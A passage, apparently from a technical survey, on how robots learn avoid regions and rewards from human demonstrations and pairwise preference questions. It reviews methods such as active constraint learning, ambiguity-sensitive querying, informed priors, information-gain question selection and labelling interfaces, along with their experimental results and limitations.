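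Demonstrations also leave the inside of a region uncertain. If a ring of forbidden cells surrounds the laptop, no trajectory from outside can reach the cells in the middle, so marking them as allowed or forbidden doesn't change the likelihood. This matters only when the robot starts a task from inside the ring, for instance after someone moves the laptop under the arm.

A handful of demonstrations also can't distinguish a prohibition from a large penalty. If crossing the laptop carries a penalty equal to 5 extra units of length, the probability of five B's is 0.17, compared with 0.21 if crossing is forbidden. That difference is far too small to decide between the two.

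A wrong assumption about the reward can also lead the algorithm to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. If the operators dislike sharp turns but the assumed reward counts only path length, the algorithm may label the corner of the desk as forbidden because nobody took the short, sharp turn there.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

The robot can close some of these gaps by asking for demonstrations in places where it is uncertain. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this by choosing the start and goal positions. Their method relies on the points where a path touches the boundary of the region. Moving inwards at such a point would shorten the path, so a constraint must be preventing it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for the best solution under constraints, express this relationship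 and give the boundary's position and the direction it faces.

The algorithm first fits a Gaussian process to these points, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every position and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the point on each where the uncertainty is highest. For each point, it picks a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted path between them should press against the boundary there. It adds the resulting demonstration to the data and repeats. Because the boundary could bulge outwards or inwards at the chosen point, the algorithm tries one start and goal pair for each case.

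In simulation, Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing the starts and goals at random. For a wheeled robot and three differently shaped regions, their method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of 2,500 test positions, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped region, their method's error rate was 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for random choice. Most test positions are far from any boundary and easy to classify, which raises both methods' accuracy. Their method improved accuracy mainly near the boundaries, where a robot looking for a short route will go. Qiu and colleagues also tested a real seven-joint arm and reported better results than random choice, but gave no accuracy figure.

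A solver that minimised path length produced all the demonstrations, so they pressed against the boundary. A human operator who stays 5 centimetres away because of a delay in the controls never touches the boundary, and the algorithm could place the boundary 5 centimetres too far out. The algorithm also proposes some risky starting points. It accepted most starts and goals if it estimated at least a 55% probability that they were outside the region, and for one kind of start it required only 30%. A team working with people would have to let the operator reject a position, and could then use the rejection as a safety label.

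### Learning without unsafe data

Zhang and colleagues developed their proof into a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, without trying the forbidden shortcuts on the robot. A neural network first learns the robot's dynamics from the demonstrations. The algorithm then takes stretches of 24 steps, creates 64 altered versions of each by adding random noise to the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where each version would lead. It keeps the versions that score higher than the original, on the grounds that an expert would have used them if they had been allowed, and trains a second network to mark them as violations. This second network is also trained to mark the demonstrations as allowed and to approximately satisfy the KKT conditions along them.

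The researchers tested the method in four simulated mazes and compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings that may contain violations. They measured the overlap between the learned and true regions as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. In this comparison, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for both methods. The overlap therefore shows how well each method located the region, but is little evidence of whether it would have got the size right by itself.

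On five simulated walking and running tasks, robots trained with the new method broke the constraint in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, 35% to 97% less often than with ICSDICE. Learning the constraint required no unsafe data, but training the final policy used 200,000 recorded steps that included violations. The new method filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured how well the network ranked unsafe states above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the demonstrations and the KKT conditions, the network scored between 0.38 and 0.52 on four of the five tasks, so the demonstrations alone gave it almost no information about states the expert hadn't visited. With only the altered versions, the average rose to 0.78, but the network classified every test state as forbidden.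 The full method averaged 0.75 and came much closer to allowing the right share of states.

All of this depends on knowing the reward. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five tasks, on one of them from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. They could reduce this increase by also training the network to match the slope of the true reward, but nobody knows that slope when the reward comes from a person. The experts here were planners and trained policies, which take shortcuts that increase reward more reliably than people do. If a human demonstrator overlooked such a shortcut, the algorithm could infer that it was forbidden.

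Much less data can be enough when the designer knows the shape of the region. In a separate test with a simulated quadcopter and a spherical obstacle whose centre was known, Zhang and colleagues recovered the radius exactly from one demonstration. The same approach was less accurate for a four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line, placing the line at −2.05 instead of −3.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

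Failures provide direct evidence about the region, but someone usually has to mark when the attempt went wrong. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid this by labelling only whole recordings. Their intended application was assistive wheelchairs, which are hard enough to steer that new users will fail often.

Their algorithm looks for a smooth function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each successful recording has a safety rating, and h must be at least that high at every point along it. Every point of a failed recording starts with a target of −0.5 or lower, including the harmless points at the beginning. To resolve the conflict, the algorithm gives each failed point j a slack variable ξⱼ, an allowance for missing its target:

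h(sⱼ) ≤ −0.5 + ξⱼ

The algorithm minimises an objective that includes the total slack. If a successful recording with a rating of 1 passes through the same point, ξⱼ has to be at least 1.5, and h stays positive there. Near the crash, no successful recording overlaps the failed one, so the algorithm needs no slack and h stays negative. Comparing successful and failed recordings thus shows which part of the failure was dangerous.

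The published result is preliminary. In a flat simulated workspace with one round obstacle, the area where h was negative matched the obstacle, even though the failed recordings stopped at its edge. The researchers gave no error rate and had not yet tested the method on a wheelchair. They observed that h was too low in one part of the workspace that few successful recordings had covered. For the same reason, a real wheelchair could learn to avoid a doorway that appears in three failed recordings and no successful one. The result doesn't show how many failed recordings a dataset needs, which would have to be determined by testing the learned reward.

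### Indifference and inattention

The methods described so far assume that the person was paying attention to the region. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone steering a coffee cup across a cluttered table while concentrating on keeping it upright. The cup passes the laptop at various distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too focused on the cup to attend to it. An algorithm that treats variation in distance as indifference will learn to pass close to the laptop in either case.

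To describe the difference, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | ω, β) ∝ exp(β₁ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here ωᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. The person is indifferent to a feature if ωᵢ is zero, but if βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula and every value of ωᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. If such a feature matters to the person, it is *underspecified*, meaning that the demonstrations contain little information about it. The robot can't distinguish an underspecified feature from one the person doesn't care about using demonstrations alone, so it has to ask the person.

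### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, the method Merker and colleagues propose, begins with a variance test, which calculates how much each feature's value varies across the demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at 8, 31, 15, 40 and 22 centimetres, the standard deviation is about 13 centimetres. If the cup's height above the table is 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 centimetres, it is about 0.7. But the algorithm can't compare these standard deviations directly, because some features naturally vary more than others.

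It therefore builds a reference for each feature in simulation. Simulated people demonstrate the task while attending to every possible combination of features. From these demonstrations the algorithm learns how much a feature typically varies when people attend to it and when they don't. It then considers every set U of features that might be underspecified and calculates

P(U | σ₁², σ₂², …) ∝ P(U) × P(σ₁² | o₁) × P(σ₂² | o₂) × …

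where σᵢ² is the observed variance of feature i, and oᵢ is 0 if the feature belongs to U and 1 if it doesn't. The algorithm selects the most probable set. With four features there are 16 sets to consider, and each additional feature doubles the number.

To keep the number small, a large language model first removes features that don't matter for the task. The researchers instructed the model to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to discard it when in doubt. This works well for laptops and people, but it could remove a feature that matters only because of an unusual personal wish, such as keeping the cup away from a particular notebook, before the robot can ask about it.

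The variance test can also fail when a feature stays nearly constant across the demonstrations. If the laptop was in the same place in every recording and the operator always took the same route, the distance to the laptop hardly varied, and the test will indicate that the operator was attending to it. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant during training as a cause of underspecification, but a test for high variance won't find them.

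After the algorithm selects a feature, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The algorithm then fits a single set of reward weights ω to the old and new demonstrations, but with different attention coefficients β. In the old demonstrations, β is low for the selected feature and high for the others, and in the new ones it is the reverse. Without this adjustment, a person who concentrates on the laptop and lets the cup tilt a little would appear to have stopped caring about spills.

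In simulation, the method started with ten demonstrations in which one or two of the four features were underspecified, then collected up to five more. It recovered the reward better than asking about random features did, and came close to a version given the underspecified features in advance. The simulated people ignored every feature the robot hadn't asked about, which fits the attention coefficients better than real people's behaviour probably would.

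### The test with 12 people

The researchers then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm, a common seven-joint research robot, to carry a mug. The participants guided the arm by hand, so the results don't include errors from teleoperation. Each person gave demonstrations after three kinds of request. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about, which was the distance from either a person or the laptop. The researchers combined each person's new demonstrations with a fixed initial set, learned a reward from them and measured how good its highest-scoring trajectories really were.

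| Request | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |

These effects are very small. A change of 1 is the whole gap between the worst and best test trajectories, so the explanation improved the result by about 2% of that gap, and the other requests made it slightly worse. The explanation differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.001), but mostly because of the attention coefficients, which the researchers used only for the demonstrations that followed an explanation. Without them, those demonstrations gave −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the coefficients in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant.

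The explanation is still useful, because the algorithm can only assign the coefficients if it knows what the person was attending to. But it is weak evidence that people demonstrated avoidance better. On average, participants kept almost the same distance from the laptop whether the robot named it or gave no guidance. Their distances varied about twice as much when the robot named the laptop, because they understood the request in opposite ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and passed closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The request identified the right feature but didn't specify what to demonstrate about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. A robot could also show two trajectories that differ in this feature and ask which is better.

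The study doesn't test the main question, which is whether demonstrators are indifferent or inattentive. The researchers told every participant in advance to keep the mug away from people and electronics, so nobody was free to be indifferent. The robot also always named the correct feature, so an error in the variance test couldn't affect the results. Participants didn't find the explanations easier to work with. Five preferred them, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

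### Adding an instruction in words

A person can also say what matters while demonstrating. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads it and produces a mask, a list of zeros and ones showing which parts of the robot's state are relevant. For this instruction, the positions of the gripper and the laptop get a 1 and everything else gets a 0. The algorithm then trains a reward model to fit the demonstrations while adding the penalty

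λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is the mask's value for part j of the state, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after a random change to that part, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all parts of the state and all states in the demonstrations. If the mask marks the table as irrelevant, the penalty rises when moving the table changes the predicted reward. This makes the model less likely to attribute a detour to the table when the laptop was the reason. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty. Deleting the irrelevant parts instead would have removed the laptop from the reward model's input.

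Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model is given a description of the demonstration and of the shortest path between the same two points, and is asked to explain the difference. This again draws an inference from the shortcut the person didn't take, but it uses the language model's general knowledge instead of a formula. Hwang and colleagues report that their method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

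If the demonstration moves away from several objects, the language model returns every instruction that would fit, and the algorithm trains on all of them. If a person steered the robot around a laptop and happened to keep it far from a bowl, the training data may therefore pair that demonstration with an instruction to avoid the bowl.

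## Collecting pairwise preferences over trajectories

Demonstrators rarely steer the robot close enough to a laptop to show what distance is too close. A designer can ask about this directly by showing a labeller one trajectory that passes the laptop at 10 centimetres and another that passes at 25, then asking which they prefer. How useful the answer is depends on which pairs the labeller sees, how well they can see the trajectories and which replies the designer allows.

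### Setting up a comparison

The trajectories can come from demonstrations, a policy's rollouts or a simulator. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) replayed human and machine-generated motions in a simulator and kept 636 in which a robot arm successfully moved a can from one table to another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) generated 50,000 trajectories by joining 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and bending each path in ten random ways. Random bending produces motions that no demonstrator would make, including some that pass over the laptop.

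A pair can show whole attempts or short segments. If the mug spends 1 second over the laptop in a 20-second video, the labeller's answer doesn't identify which second mattered. A 2-second clip narrows this down, but it may leave out the reason for the close pass, such as a person's hand on the other side. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) used questions about only the robot's next action or next few actions, asked during the task. Its algorithm interrupts the person only when the expected improvement in the robot's choice from the answer exceeds a set threshold. It also assumes that people judge an action by all the reward that will follow from it, which is hard to do when an arm has only started to turn.

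The camera view limits which distances a labeller can judge. A side view shows how high the mug is above the laptop, and a view from above shows how far it is to one side. In a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues, all 12 participants preferred to watch from the front. The researchers still used an overhead image to show how close the can came to the table's edges, because the front view didn't show this well.

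If the question doesn't name a criterion, labellers choose their own. Everyone in the preliminary study gave either safety or efficiency as their top priority, so asking only which trajectory is better produces labels that mix the two criteria. Someone who picks the route that passes over the laptop may think that crossing it is harmless, or may just like short routes. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues asked participants to rank the features before the first comparison, to encourage them to apply the same priorities throughout.

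### Which answers to allow

If labellers have to pick one of the two trajectories, they will guess when they see no difference, and the algorithm will treat the guess as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer and extended the Bradley–Terry model to include it:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) × P(ξ₂ ≻ ξ₁)

Here δ ≥ 0 is the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice. If δ is 1, the model predicts "About Equal" 46% of the time for two trajectories with the same reward, and 22% of the time when their rewards differ by 2. If δ is 0, the person always notices a difference, and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

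Labellers should be able to answer "cannot tell" separately from "equally good". A labeller who considers distances of 20 and 25 centimetres from a mug equally good has given information about the region, unlike one whose view of the mug was blocked. If both have to give the same answer, the algorithm may conclude that the distance doesn't matter. A scale for the strength of the preference can separate a slightly clumsy detour from a near collision, though people differ in what they call a strong preference.

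Labellers should also answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether each trajectory is safe. If one trajectory passes 5 centimetres above the laptop and the other passes 8 centimetres above it, the labeller will probably prefer the second, even if both are far too close. Two safety labels would show that neither is acceptable, and would provide the absolute reference point needed to set a budget.

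### The FARPLS interface

Even when the question is clear, people can miss a violation or change their criteria partway through. In the preliminary study, participants compared 36 pairs of videos in a plain interface and then talked through their decisions. One had not noticed the can bumping the table. Another initially thought the robot must never knock the can over, but treated collisions as less important after seeing the robot knock it over and still pick it up. That person's early and late answers therefore describe different avoid regions.

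Lyu and colleagues designed FARPLS to reduce these problems. It shows two videos side by side, with buttons that replay important moments, such as each collision, the can's highest point and its closest approach to a table edge. For each trajectory, a chart highlights the feature that is the most standard deviations from the dataset's average. The first pairs differ widely, so that labellers see the range of behaviour before settling on their criteria. After about every ten new pairs, the software repeats an old one. It shows a message of praise if the labeller gives the same answer as before, and otherwise suggests a break.

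The researchers tested the interface with 42 people, half of whom used a plain version with only the videos and a progress bar. Each person compared 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones.

| Average result | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
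| Confidence in answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Feeling of overlooking details, from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 3.90 |

Only the differences in consistency and time were statistically significant. FARPLS users gave one more consistent answer out of every ten and took 39% longer. The study doesn't show which part of the interface helped, and the reminders alone may have made people more careful. A labeller who misses the same collision twice still counts as consistent, so higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

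A team that adapts this interface to an avoid region should always display the distance to the object, because the chart could otherwise leave it out. Suppose the mug's closest approach to the laptop averages 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10, and the route's length averages 12 units with a standard deviation of 1. A trajectory that passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and is 14 units long is 1.5 standard deviations from average in distance and 2 in length, so the chart would highlight its length.

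### RoboArena's protocol

Labellers can also watch a real robot. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for ranking general-purpose robot policies across seven universities. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator arranges the objects, writes an instruction and runs one policy until it finishes or runs out of time, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. Hiding the identities keeps evaluators from favouring their own policies, and restoring the scene makes it less likely that the two runs differ because a laptop moved.

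The evaluator gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the policy they prefer and explains the choice in writing. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies this way. Evaluators decide for themselves what makes one policy better, which suits a general ranking but makes it hard to separate avoidance from their other reasons. The progress score measures how much of the task the robot completed, so a robot that delivers the mug by crossing the laptop could score 100. The evaluator might prefer the other policy because of the crossing, but this would be clear only from the written explanation. To learn about an avoid region, a team using this protocol would need to add a question about safety.

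Real-world comparisons take a lot of work because someone has to reset the scene after every run. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites and hired full-time operators to run them. They found that 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for about 90% agreement with the ranking from the full data when software chose the most useful pairs, compared with about 1,000 when pairs were drawn uniformly.

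### How a robot picks its next question

A robot learning a reward can also choose which questions to ask. It starts with a probability distribution over the reward weights ω and updates it after each answer q to a question Q, much as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues update theirs after each demonstration. The robot then searches for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should narrow the distribution the most.

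An earlier method, volume removal, selects the pair expected to rule out the most candidate weights. This can lead to questions that people can't answer, like the earlier one about merging speeds. If the robot's estimate of the person's preferred distance from the laptop ranges from 0 to 60 centimetres, asking them to choose between 29 and 31 would halve the range if they answered correctly. But the two motions look the same on video, so the answer will be close to random.

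Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score under volume removal. For a pair of trajectories, the score is equivalent to

1 − P̄(ξ₁)² − P̄(ξ₂)²

where P̄ is the probability that the person will choose a trajectory, averaged over the plausible weights. The maximum is 0.5, which the pair reaches when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Two copies of one trajectory always meet this condition. According to the researchers, volume removal worked in practice because search programs tended to settle on other pairs before they found this one.

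Their alternative, *information gain*, is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty in giving it:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)]

H is entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The second is how uncertain a person with a given set of weights would be about the answer, averaged over the plausible sets of weights. It is small when the choice would be easy for a person with every plausible set.

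For example, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person minds the mug crossing the laptop and that they don't.

| Pair | Chance of the second option if the person minds | Chance if they don't mind | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop, or around it | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| Around it at 29 centimetres, or at 31 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

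Volume removal rates the two pairs equally, but only an answer to the upper one tells the robot anything.

In simulations of four tasks, simulated users modelled as noisily rational gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. The researchers also tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

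The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's time or effort from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop when even the best remaining question has a negative value. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the robot stops once no pair is expected to yield more than that. The penalty can also favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as the distance to the laptop, so that the answer is easier to interpret.

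An estimate of information gain is only as accurate as its model of the labeller. If a labeller doesn't notice how close the mug comes to the laptop, they may answer at random even when the formula scores the question as easy.

### Targeting what the demonstrations missed

The initial distribution over the weights also matters. If the robot derives it from demonstrations, errors in the demonstrations carry over. For example, if the operator wasn't attending to the laptop, the distribution may be concentrated near zero for the laptop's weight, and the robot may need its first questions to correct this.

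Merker and colleagues address this in *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026. They use the variance test and language-model filter from their earlier work to sort the features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones. The algorithm draws samples of weights that fit the demonstrations and summarises them with a Gaussian distribution, whose mean is μ and whose covariance is Σ. It then edits this summary into an *informed prior*:

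P(ω | o) ∝ exp(−½ (ω − μ̃)ᵀ Λ̃ (ω − μ̃))

Here o records how the algorithm sorted the features, and μ̃ and Λ̃ are the edited mean and precision. Precision measures how tightly the distribution is concentrated around its mean. The algorithm keeps the mean and precision it estimated from the demonstrations for well-taught features, and sets both to zero for underspecified ones. This makes the prior flat for the underspecified features, so all their weights within the limit on the overall size of ω are equally plausible, and the person's answers have to determine them.

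For irrelevant features, the mean is zero and the precision is c times the median precision of the well-taught features. The algorithm asks a language model about each feature ten times, and c is the share of responses that call it irrelevant. If 9 of the 10 responses call a feature irrelevant and the median precision is 25, the feature's precision is 22.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.2. This keeps the weight close to zero without fixing it there.

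The robot then selects pairs by information gain. If the distance to the laptop is the only underspecified feature, most of the robot's uncertainty is about that distance, so the most informative pairs are those whose two trajectories pass the laptop at different distances.

The robot also tells the labeller that it is uncertain about this distance, and asks them to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories". To interpret the answer, the algorithm adds the attention coefficients βᵢ from the researchers' earlier method to the Bradley–Terry model:

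P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢ ωᵢ (Φᵢ(ξ₁) − Φᵢ(ξ₂))))

Without an explanation, every feature has the same positive coefficient. After an explanation, the features named in it keep that value and all others are set to zero, so the algorithm attributes the answer entirely to the named features.

A labeller who misunderstands the question can cause the algorithm to learn the wrong distance. Suppose one trajectory passes the laptop at 10 centimetres with the mug level, and the other passes at 30 centimetres with the mug tilted. A labeller who is asked to compare only distance, but chooses the first trajectory because the mug is level, gives the algorithm false evidence that passing closer is better.

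### Results in simulation and with 12 people

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove and a person, or a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. The robot started from ten simulated demonstrations that left one or two relevant features underspecified, which made 20 cases. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest.

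Across the 20 cases, the informed prior did on average 13.0% better than standard active preference learning after 5 questions and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations underspecified both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Suppressing only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified ones. When the algorithm wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded good evidence and needed more questions to recover.

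Explanations helped less in simulation. With one underspecified feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers kept increasing the weight on the named feature, and the other weights shrank because the method limits the total size of all the weights. A robot could therefore learn to avoid the laptop but get worse at holding the mug level.

The researchers then ran a 2×2 study in which 12 people each used the standard and informed priors, both with and without an explanation. In each condition, participants answered ten questions about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about the person. The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Either one alone helped by a similar amount, and using both helped most.

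This is good evidence that the method can recover a stated preference from few answers, but weaker evidence about preferences that people bring with them. As in their earlier study, the researchers told participants what to aim for, the robot always knew which feature was underspecified, and part of the explanation's benefit may come from the attention coefficients. In addition, simulated people provided the demonstrations, and participants saw three good trajectories before they answered.

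Participants found questions with an explanation easier to understand and answer, and their average workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't feel the questions covered the important parts of the task any better, and their rankings showed no significant preference among the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features.

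Merker and colleagues compared these workload ratings with those of the 12 people in their earlier study, who had guided an arm by hand after similar explanations. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, a significant difference. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, which was not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but with two separate groups of 12, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in mental effort. It also doesn't show how the workload of comparisons differs from that of teleoperation, which takes less physical effort than guiding an arm by hand.

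### When the questions don't recover the distance

In an appendix, the researchers describe a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. They learned the rewards in a simulated copy of the kitchen, asked ten questions and ran the highest-ranked trajectories on the arm. With the informed prior, the arm stayed away from both the cat and the stove, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected.

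Standard active learning did worse. When the demonstrations neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife substantially closer to it, and when they neglected the stove, the arm passed closer to the stove. Ten questions did not correct this in either case. Choosing questions at random led to the same problem. When the demonstrations neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar motion.

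The available trajectories help explain the difference. The simulated set contained many knife directions but fewer paths that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, because the arm had little room to move sideways. As a result, few questions could teach the robot to balance the two distances. A team can check for this before recruiting labellers by counting the trajectories with each combination of distances.

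The definition of a feature can also make a close pass look distant. The researchers measured distance from the centre of the stove. If a stove is 60 centimetres wide, a gripper 30 centimetres from the centre could be at its edge. Even a correctly learned weight would then keep the robot away from the stove's centre rather than its edge.

### Showing people unacceptable behaviour

Labellers must see a motion that crosses the laptop to reject it, but running it on a real arm could damage the laptop or injure someone nearby. A safety filter can remove such motions beforehand, but the remaining pairs give no information about the penalty for crossing. Merker and colleagues showed all their questions in simulation for this reason. Choosing pairs by information gain makes the conflict worse, because when the penalty is uncertain it tends to select the close passes that a filter would block.

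Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot datasets have the same gap, because failures are costly to produce and teams usually discard them. In one example, a two-armed robot had to put a lid on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but three reward models gave the motion high scores. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute the high scores to training data with too few examples that people had rejected.

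One objection is that the reward models lacked information about touch, force and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that human evaluators recognised the failures without it. This is a fair answer for a visibly displaced bowl, but video can hide lighter contact from people too, as it did from the person who missed the can bumping the table. Another suggestion is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, but a team that has only acceptable trajectories can't easily measure how often the model approves unacceptable ones.

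Ordinary testing already produces some unacceptable behaviour. RoboArena's evaluators see whatever mistakes the policies make, although the protocol assumes the policies are safe to run. Simulators can supply collisions that nobody wants to stage. Tian and colleagues propose using real failures to make simulated ones more realistic, but consider simulated failures a supplement to real ones, not a replacement.

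People may also judge an animated collision less severely than a real one. A team could test this by showing some pairs of harmless trajectories, such as passes at 20 and 40 centimetres, both in simulation and on the real arm. If the answers differ, people's answers about simulated collisions are also an unreliable guide to what they would reject in person.

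## Why preference answers are ambiguous

A labeller who picks a route that passes over the laptop may have misjudged the distance, wanted the coffee sooner or not seen the laptop. The answer is the same in each case, so the algorithm has to include an assumption about the reason. Some wrong answers are random errors, which go in either direction and largely cancel out over many answers. Others come from systematic ambiguity, where one cause biases many answers in the same direction.

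If each answer to a question is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time. But if glare on the video hides the edge of the laptop, so that each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and the majority of 99 about 2%. Collecting more answers then makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

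Even random errors can bias the inferred reward, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias. If the detour's reward is 4 higher than the crossing's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the detour. If labellers press the wrong button one time in ten, the share falls to 89%, and an algorithm that doesn't allow for slips infers a difference of only about 2. It still ranks the detour higher but underestimates how much people dislike the crossing.

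### Motions that look alike

Labellers often guess when two motions look alike. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people compare clips of simulated walking and running robots. The true rewards of the two clips differed by 500, 100 or 10 points, and people chose the clip with the higher reward less often as the gap shrank.

A popular way of choosing questions makes this worse. The designer trains several reward models and asks about the pair on which their predictions disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that if all the models make errors of similar size, disagreement tends to be greatest for pairs with nearly equal rewards. For example, suppose two models misjudge the difference in reward between two trajectories by 1, one too high and one too low. If the true difference is 0, they predict that people will prefer the first trajectory 73% and 27% of the time,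 a gap of 46 percentage points. If the true difference is 4, they predict 99% and 95%, a gap of only 4 points. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports the same problem with real labellers, who often found pairs chosen this way identical. The researchers let people skip difficult pairs and chose more pairs at random.

Skipped pairs are also useful data. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to represent each clip as a point. Training moves two points apart if a labeller could choose between the clips, and together if the labeller skipped the pair. Another training term keeps preferred clips near one another and away from rejected ones. The algorithm then favours new pairs whose points are separated by distances at which labellers have usually been able to choose.

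Most of the evidence for this method comes from a simulated labeller, a program that has access to the true reward and skips a pair when the difference in reward is small. On four tasks, it could answer 47% to 76% of the pairs chosen by CLARIFY, but 13% to 32% of those chosen by disagreement. It could answer 36% to 50% of the pairs chosen by a simpler baseline, which fits the argument that disagreement favours look-alike pairs.

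The researchers also ran a small test with human answers, on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. They collected 100 answers in each of three runs per method.

| Average result with human labellers | CLARIFY | Choosing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that labellers could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Score of the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

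The researchers labelled the pairs themselves, following written instructions to judge stability first, then speed and smoothness, then posture. The test therefore supports the claim that clearer pairs produce more accurate answers, but it doesn't show how well the method works with people who have their own priorities.

Choosing only the clearest pairs can reduce the robot's success. When Mu and colleagues selected pairs purely by how likely the simulated labeller was to answer, success fell from 78% to 61% at turning a dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping an object into a target area. They suspect that the selected pairs were too similar. With an avoid region, the pairs that labellers find hardest may also be the ones close to its boundary. Anyone can reject a path that carries a mug across the middle of the laptop, but that answer doesn't help the robot choose between a clearance of 10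 centimetres and one of 15.

### Motions that are equally wrong

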